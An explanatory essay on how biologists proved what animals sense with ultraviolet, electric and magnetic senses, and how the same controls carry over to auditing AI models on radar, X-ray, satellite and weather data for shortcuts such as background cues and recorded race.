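# How biologists worked out what animals perceive with senses humans lack, and what carries over to auditing AI models

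## Senses humans lack, in animals and in machines

Many animals respond to signals that people cannot perceive. Many birds and insects see ultraviolet light, some fish feel weak electric fields in the water around them, and robins and sea turtles orient by the Earth's magnetic field. Biologists had to find out what animals learn through these senses without having the senses themselves. People who audit AI models now face a similar difficulty, because some models work on radar echoes, X-rays, satellite measurements outside the visible range or three-dimensional fields of weather data. An audit investigates what such a model relies on, so that someone can decide whether to trust it for a given purpose, but the auditor has no experience of the raw signal. The term *non-human modality* covers both the animal and the machine cases. It means a kind of signal that humans have no sense organ for,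 or can perceive only after it is converted into another form.

### Three signals

Ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than violet, the shortest that people see. People see from about 400 to 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to *The spectral transmission of ocular media suggests ultraviolet sensitivity is widespread*, and the ultraviolet that matters for animal vision lies roughly between 300 and 400. One of our pigments responds to ultraviolet, as *Ultraviolet vision in birds* explains, but the human lens passes less than 5% of the light below 400 nanometres, so hardly any reaches the retina. Ultraviolet vision therefore requires an eye that lets the light in and a receptor (the cell or molecule that first turns a physical signal into a biological one) that responds to it. Most animals have both, according to *Lens and cornea limit UV vision of birds*. Most birds have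 four types of colour receptor where people have three, and the fourth is most sensitive to ultraviolet in some species and to violet in others.

Electric senses are found mostly in water, because water conducts electricity well and air does not (*Exploiting common senses*). Every organism in water has a weak, steady electric field around it, created by ions flowing in and out of its body, and an animal's breathing muscles make that field fluctuate (*Passive electroreception in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*). Animals with a passive electric sense can detect such fields, including those of hidden prey. According to Crampton (2019), in *Electroreception, electrogenesis and electric signal evolution*, about 16% of fish species have this ability.

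Two lineages of fish, one African and one South American, also have an active sense, which biologists call electrolocation. These fish produce a weak electric field and find objects by sensing how the objects distort it. Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, describe the result as an electric image, a change in the pattern of current through the skin that receptors across the body detect. This image is very different from one formed by a lens, and it works only at close range. Li and von Gersdorff (2025), in *Electroreceptors with a different kind of buzz*, note that the field weakens with the cube of distance, so it is an eighth as strong at twice the distance. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* gives a working range of about one body length for the elephantnose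 fish, a favourite laboratory species.

The Earth's magnetic field resembles that of a bar magnet. Its lines emerge in the southern hemisphere, curve around the planet and re-enter in the north. An animal could use several properties of the field, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing three of them.

- *Intensity* is the strength of the field. It runs from about 25 to 65 microtesla over the Earth's surface, by NCEI's *Geomagnetism Frequently Asked Questions*; the British Geological Survey, in BGS's *The Earth's Magnetic Field*, gives a slightly wider range of 22 to 67.
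- *Inclination* is the angle between the field lines and the horizontal, from 0° at the magnetic equator to 90° at the magnetic poles. At Frankfurt it is about 67°, with an intensity of 47 microtesla, to take the example in *The Magnetic Compass of Birds*.
- *Polarity* is the direction along the line, the property that makes one end of a compass needle point north. Reverse the entire field and each line keeps its slope in space while its polarity flips.

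The intensity and inclination of Earth's magnetic field both change with latitude, but in different patterns, so an animal that could measure them might learn roughly where it is as well as which way it faces (*Magnetic maps in animal navigation* sets out the possibilities). It is not quite certain that people lack this sense. *Human magnetic sense is mediated by a light and magnetic field resonance-dependent mechanism* reports that human subjects could orient by a magnetic field under some conditions. Even if people do have such a sense, they can't use it to find out what a robin perceives.

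### The animal's own world

The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll framed the problem in a way that biologists still use. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he argued that every animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, or environment, which consists of what the animal perceives and what it does. An animal's *Umwelt* is only part of the surroundings that a human observer sees.

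His best-known case is the tick, which an older translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, describes at length. The female is blind and deaf, and she responds to only a few things in the meadow. She waits on a twig until she detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, and then she drops. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and burrows in. If it is cold, she has missed, and she climbs back up.

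Von Uexküll recorded that butyric acid serves as a mark for the tick, without asking how it smells to her. Experimenters can use the same approach to establish which signals affect an animal, and how, while leaving open whether anyone could know the sense from the inside. The approach also works on a machine such as a radar classifier, and it doesn't require assuming that the classifier has a perceptual world. Von Uexküll would have resisted this extension, because he thought perception requires a subject and that a machine is not one. The same book is a polemic against zoologists who thought animals were machines.

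Neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of natural behaviour, turned the question into a research programme. Karl von Frisch, Erich von Holst and Theodore Bullock pioneered the field in the late 1950s. Neuroethologists prefer to study behaviour that an animal would show in the wild, and they often pick a species with an extreme version of the ability in question. Their first tool is the behavioural test, in which the experimenter counts the animal's choices, turns or attacks. These counts take the place of the spoken reports used in research on people.

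A behavioural test shows little without the second tool, stimulus control, which means changing one property of a signal while holding every other cue fixed. Otherwise there may be a confound, a cue that varies along with the signal under study and could produce the same response. For example, a bird that flies to an ultraviolet lamp might be responding to the lamp's brightness or warmth. The third tool, neural recording, measures the activity of nerve cells while the stimulus changes. It can show where in the nervous system a signal arrives and in what form, but it cannot by itself show that the animal uses the signal.

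### Four kinds of model

The AI models discussed here are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings, which training tunes on examples. The models differ considerably in their inputs and outputs.

Most radar image classifiers work on images from synthetic aperture radar. The instrument sends out radar from different angles, and a computer calculates an image from the energy and timing of the echoes. Users can then discard the timing and keep a greyscale picture of echo strength, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* explains. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested classifiers that take a 128-by-128-pixel picture and return the name of a vehicle. The name is one of ten military types in an older dataset and one of forty civilian models in a newer one.

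*EATS* (2026) describes a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of 18 pathologies. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan (2026) complains that a radiologist gets "a number and no reason". What the number measures also depends on where the training labels came from. Written radiology reports reflect the patient's history, whereas experts who label images usually see only the image, so the same disease name can stand for two somewhat different quantities. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) examines this difference between label sources.

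Satellite embedding models summarise their input as a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than answering a particular question. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations takes in a year of optical and radar satellite imagery and produces 64 numbers for every ten-metre square of land. Tessera, a comparable model, produces 128 from ten optical bands and two radar channels. Users turn embeddings into maps of crops or forest by fitting a small model to them. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, did this with simple linear formulas or by looking up the most similar labelled squares, using at most 300 labelled examples per class.

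Learned weather models take in the state of the whole atmosphere and return a later state. GraphCast, an early example from Google DeepMind, uses two states six hours apart to predict the state six hours later. In *GraphCast* (2022), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe a state as 5 surface variables plus 6 atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels. That makes 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 points on the globe, or about 235.7 million in all. The model uses its own forecasts as input for later steps, and a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) uses a reduced version that still has 83 variables at every point of a coarser grid.

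### Why looking does not settle it

Any of these inputs can be made into a picture, and a person can try to check the model's answer by looking at it. This works up to a point with X-rays, since radiologists train for years on such pictures. Radar images are harder to read by eye, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles: speckle (a grain that interfering echoes produce), geometric distortion, and the fact that a surface that scatters microwaves strongly may look ordinary in visible light.

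A screen has three colours, so to show ten optical satellite bands on it, someone must pick three and decide which becomes red, which green and which blue. There are 720 ways to do that. For the 64 numbers of an AlphaEarth embedding there are about 250,000, and Brown and colleagues say that their close-up of a place in Oaxaca, Mexico, plots "arbitrary axes". What stands out in a false-colour picture like this depends partly on those choices, and the picture may not show what the model relies on at all.

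Translation into words can also add unsupported claims. In Nagarajan's system, a language model writes the radiology report from the classifier's labels, probabilities and regions, and never sees the X-ray. It still reported a cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart relative to the chest, that nothing in the system had measured.

A high score also doesn't show which cues a model uses. Shaya's network identified the right military vehicle 99.1% of the time. When Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on what was left, it was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around a vehicle can evidently serve as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the makers didn't intend the model to use.

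### Reading and changing what is inside

Auditors with access to an AI model itself have one advantage over biologists, because they can record every number inside it without noise and change any of them. The terms for this work are easiest to learn from a toy example.

Suppose a satellite model summarises each patch of land as an embedding of three numbers, and one patch's embedding is (3, 1, 2). The model's last step reports the third number as a flood score, here 2. An observer suspects that the embedding also contains information about crops. She collects patches whose crop cover she knows and uses them to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a model's internal activity. If the probe learns to read off the second number, it returns 1 for this patch.

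The first number is harder to interpret because it rises with both water and crops. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few active items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has five features, including (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Twice the first plus the second gives (3, 1, 2), with the other three features at zero. If maps show that the first feature is active on flooded land and the second on cropland, researchers, not the model, will name them accordingly.

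Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Setting the water feature to zero changes the embedding to (1, 1, 0) and the flood score to 0. Setting the crop feature to zero instead changes the embedding to (2, 0, 2) but leaves the score at 2. So the embedding does contain crop cover, as the probe indicated, but the flood score doesn't depend on it. Steering means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Raising the water feature from 2 to 4 changes the embedding to (5, 1, 4) and the flood score to 4.

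Real cases are larger and much less tidy. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) rewrote AlphaEarth's 64 numbers using a dictionary of 1,024 features, about 16 of which were active on an average pixel. Naming the features is a separate problem. Benson and colleagues observe that one can read the text that activates a language model's feature, but the meaning of a pixel has to come from maps of what is on the ground.

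### Five claims, in order

People often say that an animal "senses" the magnetic field, or that a model "sees" a vehicle, and such words run together several claims that need different evidence. From weakest to strongest they are:

1. *Sensitivity*: the system's behaviour changes when the signal changes, whatever the route.
2. *Stimulus variable*: a particular property of the signal, such as wavelength composition or field inclination, drives the response.
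3. *Encoding*: some internal activity has a reliable relation to that property, so that an observer could read the property from it.
4. *Representation*: the system itself uses this activity as a guide to the property, and can therefore be wrong about it.
5. *Use*: the activity makes a difference to the particular output under investigation.

The fourth claim already involves some kind of use. The fifth is about a specific case, and the direct way to test it is to interfere with the activity and watch the output.

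The robin's magnetic sense shows how each claim can hold while the next fails. In spring a migrating robin heads north, but it heads south if an experimenter reverses the horizontal part of the magnetic field, so it is sensitive to the field. It responds to which way the field lines slope, rather than to their polarity as a compass needle does. *Sensing Magnetic Directions in Birds* recounts that robins also turned round when experimenters inverted only the vertical part of the field, which would not turn a compass needle.

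The rest of the example is imaginary. Although the slope drives the robin's heading, the angle of inclination might not be readable from its brain. The bird might sort fields into two kinds, those that dip ahead of it and those that dip behind, and keep no trace of whether the angle is 67° or 50°. Now suppose an experimenter finds a cell that fires faster the steeper the angle. The cell may have no effect on anything else in the brain. In that case, the experimenter can use it to read the inclination but the robin cannot, and if the cell fires at the wrong rate, the robin has not made a mistake.

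If the cell guides the robin on cloudy nights, and a false magnetic field from a coil sends the bird the wrong way, then the cell represents direction and can represent it wrongly. On a clear night, the same robin may steer by the stars instead. The cell still fires as before, but silencing it does not change the robin's heading.

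## Sensitivity: does the system respond to the signal, or to something that comes with it?

Sensitivity, the weakest of the five claims, doesn't specify how a signal affects behaviour. *Gymnarchus niloticus*, an African fish with an active electric sense, flinches when someone sweeps a bar magnet quickly past the outside of its tank. In *The Mechanism of Object Location in Gymnarchus niloticus and Similar Fish*, Lissmann and Machin (1958) got this response from half a metre away. The moving magnet induces a faint voltage in the water, which they estimated at about 0.03 microvolts per centimetre, and the fish detects that voltage. The fish is therefore sensitive to moving magnets, but this doesn't mean it has a magnetic sense.

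Having a sense requires more than sensitivity. Kalmijn (1971), in *The Electric Sense of Sharks and Rays*, knew that a ray's heartbeat slows in an electric field of a hundredth of a microvolt per centimetre. But before calling this an electric sense, he wanted to know whether the animals encounter detectable fields in their natural habitat and make significant use of them. Catfish show why he wanted this further evidence. Biologists had known since 1917 that a blindfolded catfish reacts to a metal rod several centimetres away, because metal in water generates small currents, but in 1971 they could still only guess what the ability was for.

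Even sensitivity is hard to establish, because other cues usually accompany a signal. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and that he failed when he couldn't see a face.

Hans's questioners could at least see faces, but an experimenter who cannot perceive the signal may also miss the cues that accompany it. A piece of wire in the tank is such a cue for the electric fish *Gymnarchus*, which is at least 10,000 times as sensitive to current as a catfish. Lissmann and Machin concluded that metal objects might have spoiled several of Lissmann's earlier experiments, because the fish could have been responding to currents from the metal.

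### Ants and ultraviolet light

When someone uncovers an ants' nest, the ants carry their young to a darker place. Lubbock used this habit to test whether ants respond to ultraviolet, in *Observations on Ants, Bees, and Wasps*, a paper he read in June 1881. He spread electric light into a spectrum across a nest and watched which pupae the ants moved first and where they took them. He couldn't see the ultraviolet, so he located it with paper steeped in thalline, a chemical that glows green under ultraviolet.

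At first he projected two spectra with a dark gap between them and expected the ants to put the pupae in the gap, but many ended up in the red and yellow light. He later thought the ultraviolet had probably reached further than he had supposed, so the gap that looked dark to him may have been lit for the ants. He changed to a single, purer spectrum that fell straight down on the nest, and the ants then carried most of the pupae into the dark beyond the red. In one trial they moved the pupae in the ultraviolet before those in the violet, although the ones in the ultraviolet were further away.

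The ants might have been responding to heat or brightness rather than ultraviolet. Lubbock lit one half of a nest with a magnesium spark, which is rich in ultraviolet, and the other half with a yellow sodium flame, which has little. The two halves looked equally bright to him. The ants carried the pupae to the sodium side. Because the sodium flame was hotter, he put a layer of water in front of it and checked both sides with a thermometer. The ants still chose the sodium side, even when he dimmed the magnesium light until he could barely see the pupae under it.

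His best test used carbon disulphide, a liquid that looks clear to people but blocks ultraviolet. If the ants were responding to ultraviolet, a layer of this liquid should act as shade. As predicted, they gathered under it rather than under violet glass, and moved each time he swapped the two. When he gave them similar bottles of water and carbon disulphide, they chose the carbon disulphide every time.

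Carbon disulphide also helped Lubbock separate the effect of ultraviolet from that of visible violet. Ants normally avoid violet glass, but when he laid the liquid over the glass, they sheltered there about as willingly as under an orange solution. Apparently they had been avoiding mainly the ultraviolet that came through the glass. Visible light also affected them, since they preferred red, green or yellow glass to the clear liquid. These results don't show whether ants see ultraviolet as a colour, which requires a different kind of test.

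Lubbock mentions a second substance with the same properties, sulphate of quinine. Bee researchers now use quinine solution as a punishment, because bees dislike its taste and it looks like water to people. In *Through an animal's eye* (2024), Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues found 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks with bees. None mentioned that it absorbs ultraviolet, which bees can see. In principle, a bee could pass some of these tests by seeing which drops contain quinine.

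Nobody knows whether any bee used ultraviolet to spot the quinine drops. In two older control experiments, bees failed to learn to avoid quinine drops, but the background may also have absorbed ultraviolet, which would have hidden the drops. Only two of the 22 papers report both the ultraviolet in the lighting and the ultraviolet reflectance of the background.

### The electric fish and the porous pot

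Lissmann suspected that *Gymnarchus* finds objects by the way they distort its own electric field. To test this, he and Machin needed objects that differed electrically but that the fish could not tell apart by any known sense. Alexander, who describes the work in *A New Sense for Muddy Water*, watched it as a research student sharing a laboratory with Machin.

They settled on porous pots, cylinders 15 centimetres long whose walls hardly disturb an electric field once soaked with water, so the contents determine how well the whole object conducts. The experimenters lowered a pot into the tank with a piece of fish behind it. If the pot held aquarium water, they let *Gymnarchus* eat. If it held paraffin wax, an insulator, they chased *Gymnarchus* away. A coin toss decided the order or position of the pots. On one day that they report in full, *Gymnarchus* chose correctly in all 14 trials.

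The two pots might have looked slightly different, so Lissmann and Machin substituted another water-filled pot, which the fish accepted at once. Later they used a single pot and changed its contents. Without any further training, the fish refused the food when the pot held air or distilled water, both poor conductors.

Taste was harder to rule out. Fish can taste the difference between tap water and distilled water, and a little of the pot's contents seeped out through its wall. Lissmann and Machin filled the pot with ordinary aquarium water and stood a glass tube in it, which blocks electric current but adds no taste. The fish refused again. It also accepted solutions of potassium chloride and of acetic acid when they conducted electricity about as well as aquarium water, despite their different chemistry. The fish could not have been feeling how water flowed around the pot either, because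 that depends on the pot's shape, which never changed.

With training, the fish could detect a tube two millimetres across, though not reliably. It went for the food in 134 of 167 trials without a tube and in 82 of 151 trials with one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A tube 0.8 millimetres across made no detectable difference.

The fish could not distinguish a tube in aquarium water from a pot of diluted water that distorted the field about as much. This failure is at least as informative as the fish's successes, because a fish guided by some overlooked smell or sound could probably have told the two apart.

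Lissmann and Machin also guarded against the Clever Hans problem. They had seen that a squeak from a wooden screw on the apparatus, or a light touch on the tank wall, would make a hesitating fish suddenly go for the food. They therefore ran trials in which one person, behind a screen, chose a thick or a thin tube by tossing a coin, sealed it in the pot and passed the pot to a second person. The second person ran the trial and judged from the fish's behaviour alone which tube was inside. In the series they printed, the second person was right 12 times out of 13. Guessing would do at least that well about once in 600 such series. The whole study used only two fish, but this test makes unconscious signalling a very unlikely explanation.

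### Sharks and a buried plaice

Kalmijn asked whether sharks and rays use a flatfish's weak electric field to find it. He kept fifteen small sharks and three rays in plastic pools with no metal parts. He watched five or six at a time for half an hour, usually after using a little fish juice to start them searching for food. He counted a run as positive only if the animals made at least twenty well-aimed attacks between them, each judged unmistakable by two observers, and as negative only if they made no attacks.

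He began with a live plaice, which buried itself in the sand. A searching shark that passed within 15 centimetres turned sharply towards the plaice and dug it out. The sand hid nearly all of the plaice, so the shark probably didn't find it by sight, but it might have smelled the plaice or felt the water moving through the plaice's gills.

Next Kalmijn put the plaice in a chamber of *agar*, a jelly he made with sea water, and spread sand over the top. The agar hid the plaice completely but let electric current through. Measurements of a test field with and without the chamber agreed to within 3%. The sharks still attacked from the same distance and dug just above the plaice's head, where most of its field originates, so they didn't need to see it. Control runs without the plaice drew no attacks, so the sharks weren't responding to the chamber or the sea water he ran through it.

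To test smell, he replaced the plaice with pieces of whiting, whose odour strongly excites sharks. The sharks now ignored the roof and searched around the end of the tube that carried water out of the chamber. A shark guided by smell therefore goes to the outlet, but the sharks had attacked the plaice through the roof.

The sharks might still have been sensing the plaice's movements. To test this, Kalmijn covered the agar with a plastic film a hundredth of a millimetre thick. A film that thin adds little to the damping from the agar and its stiffened roof, but it is an excellent electrical insulator. The sharks now passed close to the plaice without noticing it. He did this twice, and each time the attacks resumed in a run without the film. The film would also have stopped any scent from seeping through the roof, but the test with whiting had already ruled out scent as the explanation.

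Only the electric field was left, but Kalmijn distrusted an argument by elimination. He warned that it might show "only a limitation of the human imaginative faculty", because there could be a cue that nobody had thought of. So he replaced the plaice with two buried electrodes that produced a field of similar strength. The sharks and rays attacked the electrodes in all six runs with the current on and ignored them in three runs with it off. When he laid a piece of whiting five centimetres away, they often swam straight over it to dig at the electrodes.

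The electrodes produced the electric field without a fish, so a cue from the plaice that Kalmijn had overlooked could not explain these attacks. Kalmijn had also asked whether the animals use the field, and the attacks showed that they hunt by it. Hopkins, in *A Biological Function for Electroreception in Sharks and Rays*, credits the paper with establishing the function of the ampullae of Lorenzini, the jelly-filled organs that detect the field.

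### A magnetic response that did not replicate

Results on magnetic senses are less secure. Earlier experiments had suggested that a magnetic field affects which arm of a maze fruit flies choose and how they climb. Bassetto and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence for Magnetic Field Effects on the Behaviour of Drosophila*, tried to replicate both findings. They tested 97,658 flies in a maze and 10,960 in a climbing test, under carefully controlled conditions, and found no effect of the field. They also reassessed the earlier studies' sample sizes and statistics, and suggested that many, if not all, of the original results were false positives.

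These numbers give far more power to detect an effect than the original studies had, so the burden of proof now lies with anyone who claims one. A null result still can't rule out that some fruit flies respond to a magnetic field under some conditions, but this one makes the flies a doubtful stand-in for songbirds in the search for a magnetic receptor.

### Shortcuts

The AI counterpart of Hans's trick is the shortcut, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines formally. A task determines which input features are relevant to the answer. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

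A common example is a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so the model can score well by using the background as a shortcut, but it then misclassifies a landbird beside a lake. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. If the user wanted to classify habitats, the model should use the water, and relying on the bird would be a shortcut.

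Some spurious correlations, like this one, exist in the world. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from relying on either kind, because the images and labels don't specify which features should count. The spurious feature is often easier to learn than the intended one.

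### Radar: the vehicle or the ground?

An auditor can apply the same kind of control to a radar image as Kalmijn applied to a plaice, and with less trouble, because deleting part of an image takes one line of code. Shaya trained and tested networks on four versions of each picture:

- *Full*: the whole image.
- *Background only*: a square around the vehicle set to zero, so that only the surrounding ground remains.
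- *Target only*: everything outside the square set to zero.
- *Mask position only*: no radar data at all, just a map of which pixels the background-only version would show.

The last version is a check on the method. The square is the same size for every vehicle, so it can't reveal the vehicle's size. But in ATRNet-STAR, the newer dataset of forty civilian vehicle models, the vehicles aren't always centred, and their position might reveal the answer. The check is unnecessary for MSTAR, the older military dataset, because its vehicles are all centred.

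| Accuracy (%) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On familiar scenes, the ground alone gives 25 times the accuracy of guessing among forty vehicles. The position of the square gives only about twice the accuracy of guessing, so it explains very little of the ground's effect. The ground is probably so informative partly because the official split assigns the ATRNet-STAR images to training and test sets at random. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and many such pairs are presumably split between the two sets. Researchers have known for some twenty years that the ground is also informative in MSTAR, but the details of collection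 that might explain why are not public.

These scores show that a network can do well with either the ground or the vehicle alone. They don't show which one a network uses when it has both, because Shaya trained a separate network on each version, and the background-only network had nothing else to learn from. Belloni and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, had masked parts of the images given to a classifier that was already trained. Its accuracy on MSTAR fell from 98% to 33% without the ground and to 27% without the vehicle. This suggests that it relied on both, though the masking itself may have caused some of the loss, since an image with a large blank area is unlike ordinary training data.

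Testing networks on new scenes gives better evidence. Shaya trained networks on pictures from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. The score of the network shown only the background fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so what it had learned about the ground was almost useless in the new scenes. The network shown full images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%, and the network shown only the vehicle scored 8 points higher than that. Including the background now did harm, as one would expect if the full-image network had come to depend on the ground.

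The ground is only part of the problem, because even the target-only network dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%. Its input also included some of the surrounding ground, since the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box.

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than the main network does, even though its developers had pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images and the main network had started from ordinary photographs. The two scored the same on full MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR against the main network's 73.3%, and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR against 63.3%.

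The comparison shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to use. On new scenes, removing the background improved SARATR-X's results by 9.3 points and the other network's by 8.0, a difference too small to settle whether SARATR-X relies on the background more. Pretraining on radar did not eliminate this reliance, and the standard benchmark score did not reveal it.

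The radar's downward viewing angle can also become a cue. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on thirty vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and on the other ten only at 15°. In tests at 60°, the network identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had trained on no vehicles at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the thirty types, more than the 75% expected from random guessing. Apparently the network had learned to treat the look of a 60° image as evidence for the types it had trained on at 60°. A user who tested only those thirty types would have found the network reasonably accurate.

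### Recorded race in chest X-rays

A radar auditor can cut out the vehicle, but auditing is much harder when nobody knows where in the image the cue is. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that AI models could infer patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although clinicians could not. The finding caused alarm because a model trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut and so make systematic errors for some groups of patients.

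Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe attempts to find what in an image lets a model infer race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that the information was not confined to one part of the image. In 2023 Burns and colleagues showed that a model could infer race from an intensity histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. A histogram contains no shapes, so the model could not have been recognising a feature of the skeleton. But shades of grey can depend on the machine's settings as well as on the patient's body, so the source of the information remained uncertain. In 2024 Lotter identified technical factors as major contributors, among them view position, which includes whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

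Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used AI to look for further candidates. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among patients recorded as White, Asian and Black, and it was about 75% accurate. They then took the White and Asian patients' images that it classified most confidently, and had a system of vision and language models describe how the two sets differed. The descriptions for White patients included implanted ports with tubes ending at a particular point near the heart, and breathing tubes about 3.5 centimetres above the fork of the windpipe. Shen and colleagues think these details reflect the practice of particular institutions more than patients' bodies. Seven of the top ten descriptions for Asian patients said that something looked normal.

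They conclude that non-biological confounders largely explain how models infer race. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The system lists differences between two sets of images, and a difference may be real without the classifier depending on it. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, its first answer was right only 47% of the time. A direct test, equivalent to Kalmijn's use of electrodes, would be to remove the tubes and ports from the images, or add them to others, and see whether the inferred race changed.

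Identifying the carrier would not show whether models that diagnose disease rely on it. Sutariya and Petersen review evidence on both sides. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that standard models underdiagnosed Black patients across several diseases. Glocker and colleagues later found that such disparities tended to disappear after they controlled for confounders such as age, sex and the mix of diseases. They also found that the internal activity of models trained for a single disease distinguished racial groups about as well as that of a model trained on everyday photographs. If training for diagnosis had made race a shortcut, we would expect the disease models' activity to distinguish the groups better.

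Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a test for reliance on cues that people can't see. In addition to the model being audited, they train one model on data balanced for a sensitive attribute and another to predict that attribute. They then rank the regions of the image by their importance to each of the three models. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using the attribute as a shortcut. They tried the method on chest X-rays with sex as the attribute, so it hasn't yet settled the question about race, and its evidence is correlational.

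Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They trained a model to diagnose disease, froze it, and then trained a probe to predict race from its internal activity. They scored both tasks by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random patient in a category above a random patient outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a different dataset, the probe scored 0.623, so the model's activity contained only a little information about race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered this to 0.593 and left the diagnosis score almost unchanged. Blanking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's score further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnosis score from 0.742 to 0.696.

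Sutariya and Petersen also measured how much diagnostic accuracy differed between racial groups on the same outside images. The average difference was 0.078 AUROC with ordinary images and 0.068 with cropped ones. It was 0.079 with the blanked-out images, from which the probe recovered the least information about race.

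## The stimulus variable: which property of the signal matters?

Lubbock's ants may have avoided ultraviolet because they see it as a colour, or because it looks bright to them. Wavelength composition (how much light there is at each wavelength) and brightness are therefore two candidates for the stimulus variable, the property of a signal that drives a response.

An animal's sensitivity to a signal doesn't show which property of the signal it responds to, because the properties of natural signals tend to change together. Carotenoids, for example, are pigments that produce yellows, oranges and reds in many animals and fruits. *The carotenoid redshift* describes how, when one of these colours shifts in hue, it usually changes in saturation and brightness too. A bird that picks the reddest fruit might therefore be choosing it for its darkness rather than its hue.

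### A blue card among grey ones

An eye with only one type of receptor cannot separate wavelength from brightness. The wavelength of a photon, a particle of light, affects how likely the receptor is to absorb it, but every absorbed photon has the same effect, as *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* explains. A dim light at the wavelength the receptor absorbs best and a bright light at one it absorbs poorly can therefore produce identical responses. To see colour, an animal needs at least two types of receptor with different sensitivities, and nerve cells that compare their responses. Proof that an animal sees colour has to come from its behaviour, because some animals have receptors that play no part in colour vision.

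By 1910 several people had suggested that bees see colours, and Lubbock had trained bees to visit coloured cards for honey. *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* explains that this work did not prove colour vision, because nobody had shown that the bees' choices were independent of differences in brightness.

Karl von Frisch closed this gap in 1914, with a test that the ant researcher Auguste Forel had proposed a few years earlier. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) describes the procedure. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar water on a coloured card, for example a blue one. He then took the reward away and set out the blue card among grey cards, at first in 30 shades and later in 15. The bees still went to the blue card. If they had learned only how bright it was, they should have visited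 one of the greys as readily, because it would have looked the same to them.

This design let von Frisch test bees without knowing how bright blue looks to them, which he couldn't have measured with his own eyes. He covered the whole range of greys so that one would match the blue in brightness. The steps between the greys must be small enough for this to work, and the greys must also be neutral to the bee, which is harder for a person to check.

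*How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* disputes this evidence. Von Frisch's bees confused bluish-green with grey. His contemporary Hess put patterns behind glass to exclude smells, and found that bees trained to yellow could not distinguish it from other colours. And colour-blind people can tell many flowers apart.

The point about colour-blind people is correct but limited. Most of them have two working types of colour receptor rather than one, so they would pass the grey-card test with most colours. Passing the test can show that an animal compares at least two receptor types, but not how many. The confusion over bluish-green may have come from the cards. Light looks colourless to a bee only if it includes ultraviolet, so paper that looks grey to people but reflects little ultraviolet may look coloured to a bee. As for Hess's result, later experimenters varied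 the stimuli and rewards and confirmed that colour, rather than brightness, guided the bees.

Telling blue from grey is also a different ability from telling blue from violet. The 2023 study *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee, Apis dorsata* therefore used two versions of von Frisch's test. The bees had to find the trained colour among greys in one version and among other colours in the second.

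### Ultraviolet and mixtures

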